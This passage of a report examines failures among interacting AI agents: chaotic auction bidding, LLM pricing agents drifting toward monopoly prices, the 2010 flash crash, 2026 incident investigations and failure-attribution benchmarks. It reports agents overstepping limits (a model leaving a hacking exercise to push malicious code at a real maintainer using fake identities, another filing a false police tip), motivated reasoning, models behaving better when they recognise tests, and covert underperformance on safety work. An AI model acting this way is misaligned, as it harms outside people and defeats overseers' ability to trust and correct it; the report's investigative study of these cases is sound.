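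These learning rates are very high. At a rate of 1.61, a bidder that has just paid 1 for an item worth 2 multiplies its bids by five before the next round. The proof also requires both bidders to start with the same multiplier. The chaos disappears if the software never bids less than an item's value, which is a natural restriction because lower bids bring no advantage in this kind of auction. The bids then alternate predictably between two levels.

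In another example from the same paper, a single learning bidder faces many items with different minimum prices and adjusts its multiplier m by adding to it instead of multiplying it. After rescaling, the multiplier follows the rule x → rx(1 − x), where r is 1 + η. At a learning rate of 3, this is exactly the rule in the table above. Chaos can therefore arise with only one learner, although the overshooting of several learners can add up in a way that one learner's cannot.

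Bidders that adjust continuously, by tiny amounts, cannot overshoot, but in larger markets they may still not settle. Earlier work had proved that they do settle when there are two bidders and two items. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that a suitably designed market of such bidders can imitate a broad class of physical systems as closely as desired, including Chua's circuit, a simple electronic circuit whose voltages vary chaotically.

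In the imitation of the circuit, each voltage or current corresponds to one bidder's multiplier. Some quantities in the circuit push others up, but a rival's higher bids can only push a bidder's multiplier down, by raising the price that bidder pays. Mirror bidders supply the missing upward push. A mirror bidder's multiplier stays close to 3 − m, where m is the multiplier it mirrors. When m rises, the mirror bidder's multiplier falls, so the bidders competing with it can bid more. In simulations of the finished market, the gap between two nearby starting points doubled about every five units of time. No multiplier has to fall below 1, so the restriction that removed chaos from the smaller example would not prevent chaos here.

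The proof establishes that the market imitates the circuit, but the evidence that this imitation is chaotic comes from numerical calculation. The researchers also chose every item, value and minimum price to reproduce the circuit. The result shows that such a market can exist, but does not estimate how often a real advertising exchange would behave like one.

### From the equations to a marketplace

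The agents in all of these models follow a fixed formula, and many of the proofs hold only if the agents are alike. Firms on a real marketplace use different software, start at different times and react to outside news. These differences might break up the synchronised overshooting or create new instabilities, and the theorems do not show which. The pump firm's agent has fixed weights and a file of notes, so it has no learning rate in the sense these models use. Nobody can apply a critical number of agents from these papers to the valve market.

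What the results do refute is the belief that a market must be predictable if every agent in it is simple, deterministic and cautious.

### Totals that stay within bounds

Some chaotic systems, like random ones, are predictable on average. Under the rule x → 4x(1 − x), nobody can predict from an imprecise measurement of x whether it will exceed 0.9 at step 1,000. But from almost any starting value, x exceeds 0.9 in about one step out of five.

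Similar results exist for auctions. Anagnostides and colleagues cite work by Gaitonde and colleagues (2023) and Lucier and colleagues (2024) on closely related bidding rules. These rules guarantee at least half of the best achievable liquid welfare, a measure of the total value that bidders receive, capped at what they can pay. The guarantee holds even if the bids never settle.

The two-bidder example does better than half. Each bidder always wins its favourite item, so the total value is 4 in every round. Simulated average revenue also approached 4, which follows from the update rule. Each round changes the logarithm of m by η(2 − m). Since m stays within a fixed range, these changes must cancel out over time, so the average of m, which is also the average price, must approach 2.

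Other chaotic markets do worse. In the example with a single bidder and minimum prices, average value and revenue fell well below their levels when the bids settled. A guarantee of half the best total also leaves room for a large loss. Because it covers all bidders together, it might be useful to a regulator or an auction house, but it doesn't help an individual advertiser that overpaid or a firm with a bill for €240,000.

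### Branch points in a committee of language models

Language-model agents influence each other through text, and one changed word can end up in everything the others read afterwards. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) tested the effects of such a change in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*. Five agents running on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, spent 20 rounds discussing three ways to finance health care and then made a joint decision. The software always picked the highest-scoring token, and every message went into a transcript that all later speakers received. All 1,280 unaltered replays of selected messages matched the original, as did 16 replays that continued to the final decision.

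The researchers then altered the numbers inside the model at a single token, by amounts from zero to the full size of the model's internal state at that point. They chose some tokens where the two best candidates had nearly equal scores and others where the best candidate was far ahead. Where the scores were nearly equal, the text changed within the next ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials. Where one candidate was far ahead, it changed in none of 2,560. Without the two largest alterations, the counts were 142 of 3,840 and none of 1,920.

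Most wording changes probably do not matter, so Shimao and Khern-am-nuai followed 15 of the changed messages from close calls through the rest of the discussion. The text continued to differ in all 15 cases. An agent's stated preference or the decision changed in four cases, including three in which the committee reached a different final decision.

Three in 15 is not a failure rate, because the researchers selected cases where the text had already changed. They also did not model their alterations on the rounding differences that occur on a busy server. They did not test a single agent writing alone, so the experiment cannot show that a committee magnifies small changes more than one agent does. It does show that a decision can be reproduced exactly and still depend on a choice between almost equally likely words.

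### High prices that nobody asked for

In other experiments, groups of agents arrived at steady, high prices, although each agent's instructions mentioned only its own firm's profit. These prices would attract less attention than erratic ones.

Economists compare such prices with two benchmarks. At the competitive price, no seller can gain by changing its own price alone. The monopoly price is what a single owner of all the sellers would charge to maximise their joint profit.

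In the best-known early experiment, published by Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello in 2020, sellers set prices using Q-learning, a method in which an agent tries out actions and records how well each has worked in each situation. After long training, the sellers kept prices above the competitive level without communicating. When one cut its price, the other cut its own and then gradually raised it again over several periods, much as members of a cartel punish a cheat. Critics replied that firms would not use such algorithms because training is slow and expensive, and competitors can easily exploit the trained algorithms. Some also argued that prices were high because the agents had explored too little, not because they were coordinating.

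Language models need no such training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the same kind of simulated market for 300 periods. Each agent received the prices of the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and the plans it had written. Neither agent was told how demand worked or that its competitor was a computer. The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two instructions, both of which asked for maximum long-run profit. One added a warning against actions that "undermine profitability", and the other a reminder that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales.

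Prices rose above the competitive level under both instructions, but they were markedly higher under the first, where total profits came close to those of a monopoly. Agents under the first instruction answered correctly when asked whether a lower price sells more, so the reminder in the second instruction changed the outcome without giving the agents new information. Fish and colleagues found similar results in 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

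Fish and colleagues also tested whether the warnings against price wars in some of the agents' plans helped keep prices high. They rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence of this kind, and let the agent set the price again. Over 3,024 such comparisons, the price rose by 0.039 on average, in a market where the monopoly markup is about 0.93. Inserting sentences about undercutting instead lowered it by 0.038. The warnings about price wars were therefore one cause of the high prices, though a single sentence had a small effect. Because the researchers controlled both sellers and had saved everything, they could rerun the market with one thing changed, as a court in the valve dispute would want to do.

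Asking GPT-4 in advance whether it would lead a seller into collusion would not have helped, because it answered no when Fish and colleagues asked. Several merchants could each receive that assurance, act in good faith and still overcharge their customers.

The newest experiment, *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), mixes different models in one market. It used four sellers and the cheapest model from each of four companies, with reasoning set to the minimum. It tested eleven combinations, each in 20 runs of 200 periods. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. In the table, 0% means competitive profit and 100% means monopoly profit.

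| The four sellers | Profit | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| 4 Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| 4 DeepSeek Flash | 24% | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| 4 GPT-5 nano | −15% | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
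| 1 of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

Averaging the single-model results would have predicted the mixed markets badly, giving 48% for Gemini with DeepSeek, 52% for Claude with DeepSeek and 40% for all four. Lee attributes much of the pattern to the models' opening prices and when they stop adjusting them. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, and after about 30 periods both mostly stopped adjusting, so prices stayed where they were. GPT-5 nano never stopped adjusting, and only 11 of the 100 runs that included it settled, compared with 102 of the 120 without it.

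Identical markets also ended at different prices. Half of the runs with four DeepSeek sellers finished near the competitive price and the other half between 1.6 and 2.2, though only random sampling distinguished them at the start. Final profits were much easier to forecast once a run was under way, because profits in periods 51 to 100 predicted them well.

The individual comparisons are less certain than they appear in the table. After correction for the number of tests, none of the seven differences between mixed and unmixed markets was significant on Lee's main measure. With the same settings, markets of Gemini and GPT-5 nano reached 5% of the monopoly gain one day and 65% the next. The difference could be chance, or a provider may have changed its model overnight.

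"Collusion" may also be the wrong word. In economic theory, colluding sellers keep prices high because each expects the others to punish a price cut. Lee's Gemini and Claude sellers, once settled, responded to a new undercut with a cut of their own only about one time in five. A seller that dropped to 1.50 while its three rivals stayed at the monopoly price would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. These agents look more like sellers that have stopped competing than like a cartel, and a competitor willing to undercut them could take their customers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that high prices are harder to sustain when some agents are less patient than others, because an impatient agent gains more from an immediate cut. It also notes that large-scale field data do not yet exist because companies have only recently begun using language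 models for pricing.

Evidence from real markets therefore concerns older pricing software. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites research that found automated repricing to be widespread on Amazon's marketplace, so many sellers there already compete with other sellers' programs. The most telling field study that Lee reviews, by Assad and colleagues (2024), examined petrol stations in Germany. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had, so a station owner who tested the software against a human competitor would have seen no increase.

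## What have investigators been able to reconstruct after real incidents?

Investigators of a real incident start from whatever records people happened to keep, and they often cannot rerun the event the way Fish and colleagues could rerun their simulated market. Reconstructing an incident is hard even when the programs involved follow rules that anyone can read, as they mostly did in the US stock market crash of 2010.

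### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. At its low, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points on the day. Some shares briefly traded at a cent and others at $100,000. Records of the share trades were spread across many trading venues, but one exchange held the records for the contract that turned out to matter most.

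Staff at the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* nearly five months later. They traced the crash to the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows an index of 500 large US companies. At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The program kept its sales at about 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

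That rule is safe only if heavy trading means many willing buyers. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the fund's contracts and then passed them back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The fund's program counted all of this as volume and sold faster. As an invented example, if traders exchange 20,000 contracts in one minute, the program sells 1,800 in the next. If the same contracts circulate until volume reaches 100,000, it sells 9,000, although no new buyer has arrived. The E-mini lost more than 5% in under five minutes. The exchange's software then halted trading for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover.

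CME Group, which runs the exchange, disputed this account the next day, saying that the fund's contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and that the program had sold more than half of them while prices were rising again. Nanex, a market data firm, examined the fund's individual trades and argued that the program had mostly waited for buyers instead of lowering its prices to find them. The regulators' figures support CME on the timing, because the program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by the low point. The program could still have contributed to the fall, because the same rate of selling can do much more damage when buyers have withdrawn, and the regulators had blamed the combination of the program's selling and the lack of buyers.

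High-frequency traders were also under suspicion. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun (2017) used records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade and found that these traders' trading pattern did not change when prices fell. This is evidence against a sudden change in strategy, though a constant strategy can still make a fall worse.

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US authorities announced charges against Navinder Sarao, whom the 2010 report had not mentioned. He traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. According to the charges, he used a program to place large sell orders that he intended to cancel before anyone accepted them, a practice called spoofing. The orders made other traders think that many sellers were waiting. On the day of the crash, his program changed or replaced such orders more than 19,000 times. They made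 up at least a fifth of all E-mini sell orders at the exchange until he switched the program off about five minutes before the low.

The exchange had Sarao's orders in its files all along. But orders cancelled before they execute appear only in the order records, which are much larger than the trade records, so an investigator has to know what to look for.

Navinder Sarao, the trader charged over the 2010 flash crash, pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing. The evidence of his intent included e-mails asking programmers for software that would keep his orders from being filled. Because he pleaded guilty, no trial tested how much he had contributed to the crash, and his guilt did not depend on it. The CFTC's head of enforcement had called him at least "significantly responsible" for the order imbalance that preceded the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin examined the exchange's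 order messages in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2016) and concluded that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused it. They found the regulators' original explanation consistent with the data.

Investigators therefore know who traded what and when, and what Sarao intended, but they still disagree about how much of the fall to blame on each participant. Settling that would require rerunning the afternoon once without the fund's program and once without Sarao's orders, with thousands of other traders reacting as they would have that day.

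### Rerunning an agent after an attack

In a case from July 2026, investigators could at least run the agent again. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well several models could hack. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had given the agents access to the real internet and switched off the developers' misuse filters.

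According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. An agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had gone outside the exercise, submitting malicious code to a real software project and using invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

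AISI established what had happened from transcripts of the runs, which included the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. It reviewed all 122 runs, partly with software and partly by hand, and found 19 actions outside the task, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI published these findings on 4 August, a week after the alert.

AISI could not yet determine whether Mythos 5 had understood that its target was real. In its chain of thought, Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if the designers of the exercise had made them up. If it attacked because it believed this, knowing that the people were real should have stopped it.

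AISI's researchers tested this by rerunning the agent with better information (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). In long tasks, software routinely replaces a model's earlier history with a summary. The researchers used this feature to summarise the history up to the moment before the agent submitted its code, and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another model simulated responses from the outside world, so nothing reached the internet. The researchers also asked Mythos 5 directly whether continuing would harm a real person.

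With about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But even with all 16 statements, it continued in all 25 runs, either attacking or preparing to attack. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate under that prohibition could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but the prohibition clearly had far more effect than the statements.

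In these reruns, unlike in a strict replay, the researchers deliberately changed the conditions, which let them test a counterfactual. Mythos 5 would probably have continued even if its records had made clear that the maintainer was real, so the mistake about "personas" does not explain the attack.

Asking the models directly was less reliable. In one comparison, six of the seven models frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they answered that an attack would harm real people. For three of those six, the gap between answers and actions almost disappeared when the question was whether the maintainer was real. A court that treated a model's answers as testimony about what it had "known" could therefore reach different conclusions depending on how a lawyer phrased the question.

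Järviniemi and colleagues interpret the attack as a sign of "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model reached whatever conclusion would let it continue the task. They listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a settings file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the target was simulated, although many human programmers keep such files. In 12%, it cited the date being 2026, although that was the correct date.

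Mythos 5 also made more of these errors than less capable Anthropic models, so a general lack of ability does not explain them. The counts depend partly on another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, which classified the answers and was also one of the models tested. A consistent bias is not enough to establish a motive. The researchers think the bias probably served the goal of completing the task, but acknowledge that this is difficult to analyse.

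AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October, 87 days after the alert. Anthropic judged the conduct severe, as Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested but disagreed about why newer models behaved better.

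In AISI's 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. The newer models may be better trained, but they also recognised much more often that their conduct was being tested, and AISI could not separate the two explanations. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently in real use.

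### The limits of a developer's own investigation

AISI suspects that training had rewarded Mythos 5 for reaching conclusions that helped it finish tasks, but AISI couldn't check this without the training records, which Anthropic has. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents, in which its models had gained access to outsiders' real systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

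Even finding the incidents was difficult. Anthropic found three in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a group of transcripts, which the company found in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluation organisation that had not yet begun its investigation. One of these transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

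Anthropic also withdrew part of its first explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their chains of thought. Later tests undermined this explanation, as separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when shown individual pieces of the evidence without the preceding history. The company concluded that it should not have made strong claims about what its model believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

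Reruns also changed the interpretation of good behaviour. An internal research model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real. When Anthropic restarted the model from points in the same transcript, however, it continued the attack in most of the new runs. It may have stopped the first time by chance, which an investigator could not have determined from the original transcript alone.

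Anthropic had full access but did not find a single root cause. It found biased reasoning in training records, but the rate did not rise during training, which suggests that training did not directly reward it. This is evidence against AISI's hypothesis but does not rule it out, since a bias could arise early in training or from several sources together. Measurements of the model's internal activity gave only weak evidence that its statements differed from its internal state. OpenAI also had full access to its model, GPT-6 Astra, but reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that it had not found the exact cause of a drop in the quality of the model's work.

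A developer also decides which findings to publish and when. Anthropic gave METR access to transcripts and allowed employees to share confidential information with it. METR will also review the AISI incident. AISI needs this outside review because its own choices about internet access and monitoring contributed to the incident.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, a smaller Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. The form indicated that the sender might have information about one of the cases. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic notified them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then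 found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

The two sets of records settled the basic facts quickly once someone compared them. The police could confirm that the tip had arrived and what had happened to it, and Anthropic could identify the model and its instructions. The instructions also explain much of what happened, because an agent that invents and performs tasks on random pages will sooner or later reach a form that goes to a real person. It is harder to establish why the model completed this form instead of choosing a harmless task.

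Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups such incidents into categories, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The company described their real-world impact as minimal. It withheld some details and the names of the organisations involved, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and partly at their request. Those are good reasons, but the missing information makes it harder for outsiders to check the company's account.

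The police disagreed with Anthropic mainly over the delay. They called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report the incident "unacceptable", according to One News Page's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The delay did no harm because the spam filter had caught the tip. If a detective had received it, the police could have spent those weeks investigating a fabricated lead.

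### What access, records and replay contributed

In all three cases, investigators could tell from records who had done what, and the long delays were mainly because nobody had looked in the right place. Sarao's orders were in the exchange's files for almost five years before he was charged, and Anthropic's fourth incident was in its transcripts for about seven months. Software that searches records for the agent and step at fault might shorten such delays, if investigators know which records to search.

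Connecting an action to its source depended on access to the agent's transcripts. The Philadelphia police had the tip and the software maintainer had the malicious code, but Anthropic and AISI had the transcripts that explained them. Both organisations came forward, but if they had kept quiet, the people affected might never have learned which agent was involved, whatever the liability rules.

Investigators learned most about motive by replaying incidents under altered conditions. The replays showed that Mythos 5's supposed mistake did not explain its conduct, and that another model's restraint may have been accidental. But AISI could rerun only the agent, and had to simulate the maintainer and the rest of the internet. The pump firm could likewise rerun its purchasing agent with a price quoted per valve instead of per box and see whether the order still went through at €120, but it would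 have to invent the replies of the three suppliers' agents.

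## Can a failure be traced to one agent in a chain?

When several agents share a task and it fails, engineers want to know which agent went wrong and at which step. Researchers have built software to find this out, a process they call failure attribution. The software could spare investigators some of the transcript reading that the incidents of 2026 required.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave failure attribution the definition that most later work uses. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run, replace the agent's action at step i with a correct one, keep everything before it the same and let the run continue from there. If Z becomes 0, step i is a decisive error. A run can contain several decisive errors, so Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest:

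i* = the smallest i for which correcting step i changes Z from 1 to 0

The responsible agent is the one that acted at step i*.

### Two corrections that would each have worked

Suppose the pump firm also runs a checking agent, bought from a different vendor, that compares each order with past prices. The log of the valve purchase might then show six main steps.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
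| 1 | Purchasing agent | Asks for a price for 2,000 valves |
| 2 | Supplier's agent | Quotes €120, mentioning "box of ten" only in the attached product sheet |
| 3 | Purchasing agent | Records €120 as the price of one valve |
| 4 | Checking agent | Notes that the usual price is €12, but approves the order because stock is low |
| 5 | Purchasing agent | Orders 2,000 valves at €120 each |
| 6 | Supplier's agent | Accepts the order |

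The firm would have paid €24,000 if the purchasing agent had divided the price by ten at step 3, and it would have bought nothing that night if the checking agent had blocked the order at step 4. Either correction would have prevented the €240,000 bill, so the errors at both steps are decisive. Step 3 gets the blame because it came first.

Choosing the earliest step is a convention that gives engineers a single place to start repairs, but correcting step 4 would also have prevented the purchase. The convention attributes the failure to the vendor of the purchasing agent and not to the vendor whose product was meant to catch such mistakes. A court deciding who was at fault would want to know what each vendor had promised and how carefully each had worked.

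People also have to agree on which actions were wrong, because the log records only what the agents did. If a seller should always state the unit next to the price, the earliest error is at step 2 and the supplier's agent is responsible, but if quotes per box are normal in the valve trade, step 2 was correct. Step 6 is open to the same argument, because the supplier's agent accepted ten times its own asking price when it could have stopped the sale by refusing.

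### Other rules, and experts who disagree

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule. It looks for the point at which failure became inevitable, and it treats a mistake as recoverable as long as a later agent has the job of catching it. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier two steps later misses it, the paper attributes the failure to the verifier. Under this rule the valve purchase is the checking agent's failure, so two research groups using different rules could read the same log correctly and name different vendors.

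Sometimes no single correction would prevent the failure. Suppose the purchasing agent had also ordered 20,000 valves instead of 2,000. The bill would be €2.4 million, and correcting either the price or the quantity alone would still leave €240,000 to pay. For such cases, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the correction that reduces the failure most, but here both corrections reduce it equally.

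*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead divides responsibility between interacting steps using Shapley values, a method from game theory. A step's share is the difference that correcting it makes, averaged over every possible order of corrections. With the wrong price and the wrong quantity, both corrections are needed to prevent the failure, so only the second one made changes the outcome, and each mistake gets half the responsibility. For steps 3 and 4 of the original log, either correction is enough, so only the first one made changes the outcome, and each step again gets half. Equal shares can therefore mean that both corrections were necessary or that either would have been enough, and a court might treat those two situations very differently.

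Experts also disagree when they read real logs. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently mark the faulty steps in 289 logs, and the experts differed in up to about 60% of cases. In one illustration, the agents start by writing code, which one analyst considers reasonable and another, who expects them to search the web first, considers an error. Chen and colleagues measured agreement among their own experts before any discussion. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it was 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step.

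### From Who&When to the results of 2026

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed runs from 127 systems in a dataset called Who&When. Of these, 58 came from a team of agents designed by hand and 126 from teams assembled by software. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and step in each run and discussed uncertain cases until they agreed. They judged from the logs what a correction would have achieved, without rerunning the systems.

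The researchers then tested three ways of using a language model to find the same answers. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and stops when it identifies a decisive error. In binary search, it predicts which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step remains.

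The all-at-once method was best at naming the responsible agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%, and the step-by-step method was best at naming the step, with 14.2%. Naming the agent is easier because a run has far fewer agents than steps. Wang and colleagues report that step accuracy on Who&When averaged around 15% for logs of ten steps and dropped to nearly zero for logs approaching a hundred.

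Newer methods do considerably better. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that first works out which steps used information from which earlier steps. It then traces the failure back along these links, picks up to four candidates, and asks a model whether repairing each one would have prevented the failure. In the paper's comparison, this method found 33% of the steps in the hand-designed set, while the all-at-once method found 5%.

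Better models also help. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply gave the logs to several models released in 2026. In *CoEvo-RSI*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on about 3,400 labelled failures from other collections and tested it on TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues' collection of 220 failed runs.

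| Source | Failed runs | Information available | Best for agent | Best for step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, hand-designed | Task and log, without the correct answer | 74% | 33% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, software-assembled | Task and log, without the correct answer | 69% | 50% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Who&When, hand-designed | Log | 82% | 39% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Who&When, software-assembled | Log | 67% | 52% |
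| Chen and colleagues | TraceElephant | Full log, correct answer and a system to rerun | 67% | 33% |
| Su and colleagues | TraceElephant | Log, plus training on other failures | 71% | 38% |

Zheng and colleagues' percentages appear to come from test sets of only 28 and 63 runs, so the true rate behind their 39% could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 58%. Their best agent and step figures also come from different models, as do Su and colleagues'. In Liao and colleagues' comparison, the 69% comes from an earlier method called CHIEF. Their own method reached 67% there and achieved the other three figures. Even with these caveats, the best methods now name the right agent about two-thirds to four-fifths of the time on logs of ordinary failures, and the right step about a third to half of the time.

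Larger models may not be needed to trace failures more accurately. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a small model, Qwen 7B, as it processed the software-assembled logs. The classifier found 48% of the failing steps, while prompting the model directly identified only 13%. The classifier's training on labelled failures, which the model did not have, could account for part of the gap.

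### High scores that do not carry over

Some published scores are much higher. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying a successful run up to some point and then inserting an error, so the correct answer is known without consulting experts. On the runs recorded as text, *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the exact step where the error occurred 91% of the time, using a fairly simple statistical model of words and word fragments trained on other runs from the same collection.

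The same approach found only 27% of the steps in TraceElephant and 37% in Who&When runs, where the failures occurred naturally. On Who&When Pro, it still found 87% after Duan and colleagues hid the words that carried the content, so inserted errors probably change the text's form in ways that natural mistakes don't. On agent software missing from its training data, its accuracy over all runs fell to 49%, no better than always naming the last step.

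Always naming the last step can score well on other data. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, report that this rule was right 67% to 96% of the time on their customer-service runs. Most of those failures were omissions, in which the agent gave up while it could still have succeeded. If the purchasing agent had forgotten to order valves, it could have corrected the omission at any time before the warehouse ran out, so no single step would stand out. For such failures, the labels by convention mark the point where the agent gave up, which is usually at the end.

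Naagarajan and Streif also used replay to look for a step after which success was impossible. They found such a step in only 66 of 596 failed runs, and for those runs the last-step rule was hardly better than chance. A firm buying attribution software should therefore ask for results on natural failures in systems like its own and a comparison with simple rules like this one.

### Testing a correction by running it

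Most of these methods guess what a correction would have done. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, ran the corrections instead, using 62 failures from a simulated online shop. A model read each failed run and proposed one replacement action. The researchers restored the shop to its state just before that step, carried out the new action and let the original agent continue, five times in all. They also ran five continuations with the agent's original action, and scored each correction by the difference:

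repair = success rate after the correction − success rate after the original action

The comparison matters because agents often succeed on a second attempt. When Canale and Soulis restarted runs at random steps without correcting anything, 28% succeeded. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51 percentage points, though none of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Five of the failures were never repaired by any model.

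One failure could apparently be corrected at either of two steps. An agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and the run failed because the e-mail to the customer was missing or incomplete. Seven models rewrote the e-mail at step 43, which led to success in all five continuations, compared with one in five for the original e-mail. Two others made the agent look up an order at step 34, which led to success in three of five continuations, compared with none of five without the lookup. The evidence for step 34 is weaker, because even if the lookup made no difference, all three successes would occur in the corrected continuations about one time in twelve. If the effect is real, the earliest-step rule would select step 34 over step 43, even though the correction at step 43 worked more often.

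Results like these also expose a gap in the definition, which assumes that a correction either makes a failed run succeed or does not. When agents act partly at random, a correction changes the probability of success, so someone has to decide how large a change makes an error decisive.

### Logs that belong to different companies

Each system in these tests has one operator, who can record everything. On an open marketplace, nobody would have the whole six-step log. Only the supplier can know why its agent quoted per box and accepted the inflated order, and it may refuse to disclose this to protect trade secrets or its position in the dispute.

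When Chen and colleagues removed each agent's inputs and the description of the system, accuracy fell from 66% to 54% in identifying the agent responsible for a failure and from 30% to 17% in identifying the step. Tracing a failure could be harder in a marketplace, because they removed only some information about each agent, while an uncooperative supplier withholds everything about one.

Missing records can also bias the result. If only the pump firm hands over its internal log, the earliest visible mistake will probably be the pump firm's. A company that keeps and shares good records may look more at fault than one that does neither.

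Even when every company shares its log, investigators still have to combine the logs. One company may record each message as a step, while another records a whole negotiation as one step. Their clocks also may not match. Suppose the pump firm's agent sent a cancellation at 02:14:05 by its own clock, and the supplier's agent accepted the order at 02:14:03 by its own. If the supplier's clock was four seconds behind the pump firm's, the acceptance actually came two seconds after the cancellation. Recording which message each reply answers helps, because a reply must come after that message. But this doesn't show the order of two messages that crossed in transit.

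The supplier's agent usually cannot be rerun as it was that night, even if the supplier agrees, because it has taken new notes since then and its model may have changed. Some corrections can still be tested. If the checking agent had blocked the order at step 4, the dealings would have ended there, so the supplier's agent's reply would not matter. Correcting the price at step 3 requires only the modest assumption that the supplier would have honoured its own offer. But the result of bargaining harder would depend on replies from an agent that has since changed. The pump firm can therefore test its own safeguards much more reliably than its claims about the supplier's agent.

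### What a replayable record contains

Engineers can replay the night unchanged by feeding the suppliers' recorded messages to the purchasing agent. If a correction makes the purchasing agent send a different message, the recorded replies no longer fit, and the suppliers' agents have to run too. A record that supported both kinds of replay would need the following.

| Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|
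| Each agent's exact model, instructions, tools and program code | A later version may act differently |
| Everything each agent received at each step, including retrieved notes | Any of it may have affected the choice |
| Every output, tool call and tool result | Engineers can check the rerun against the original |
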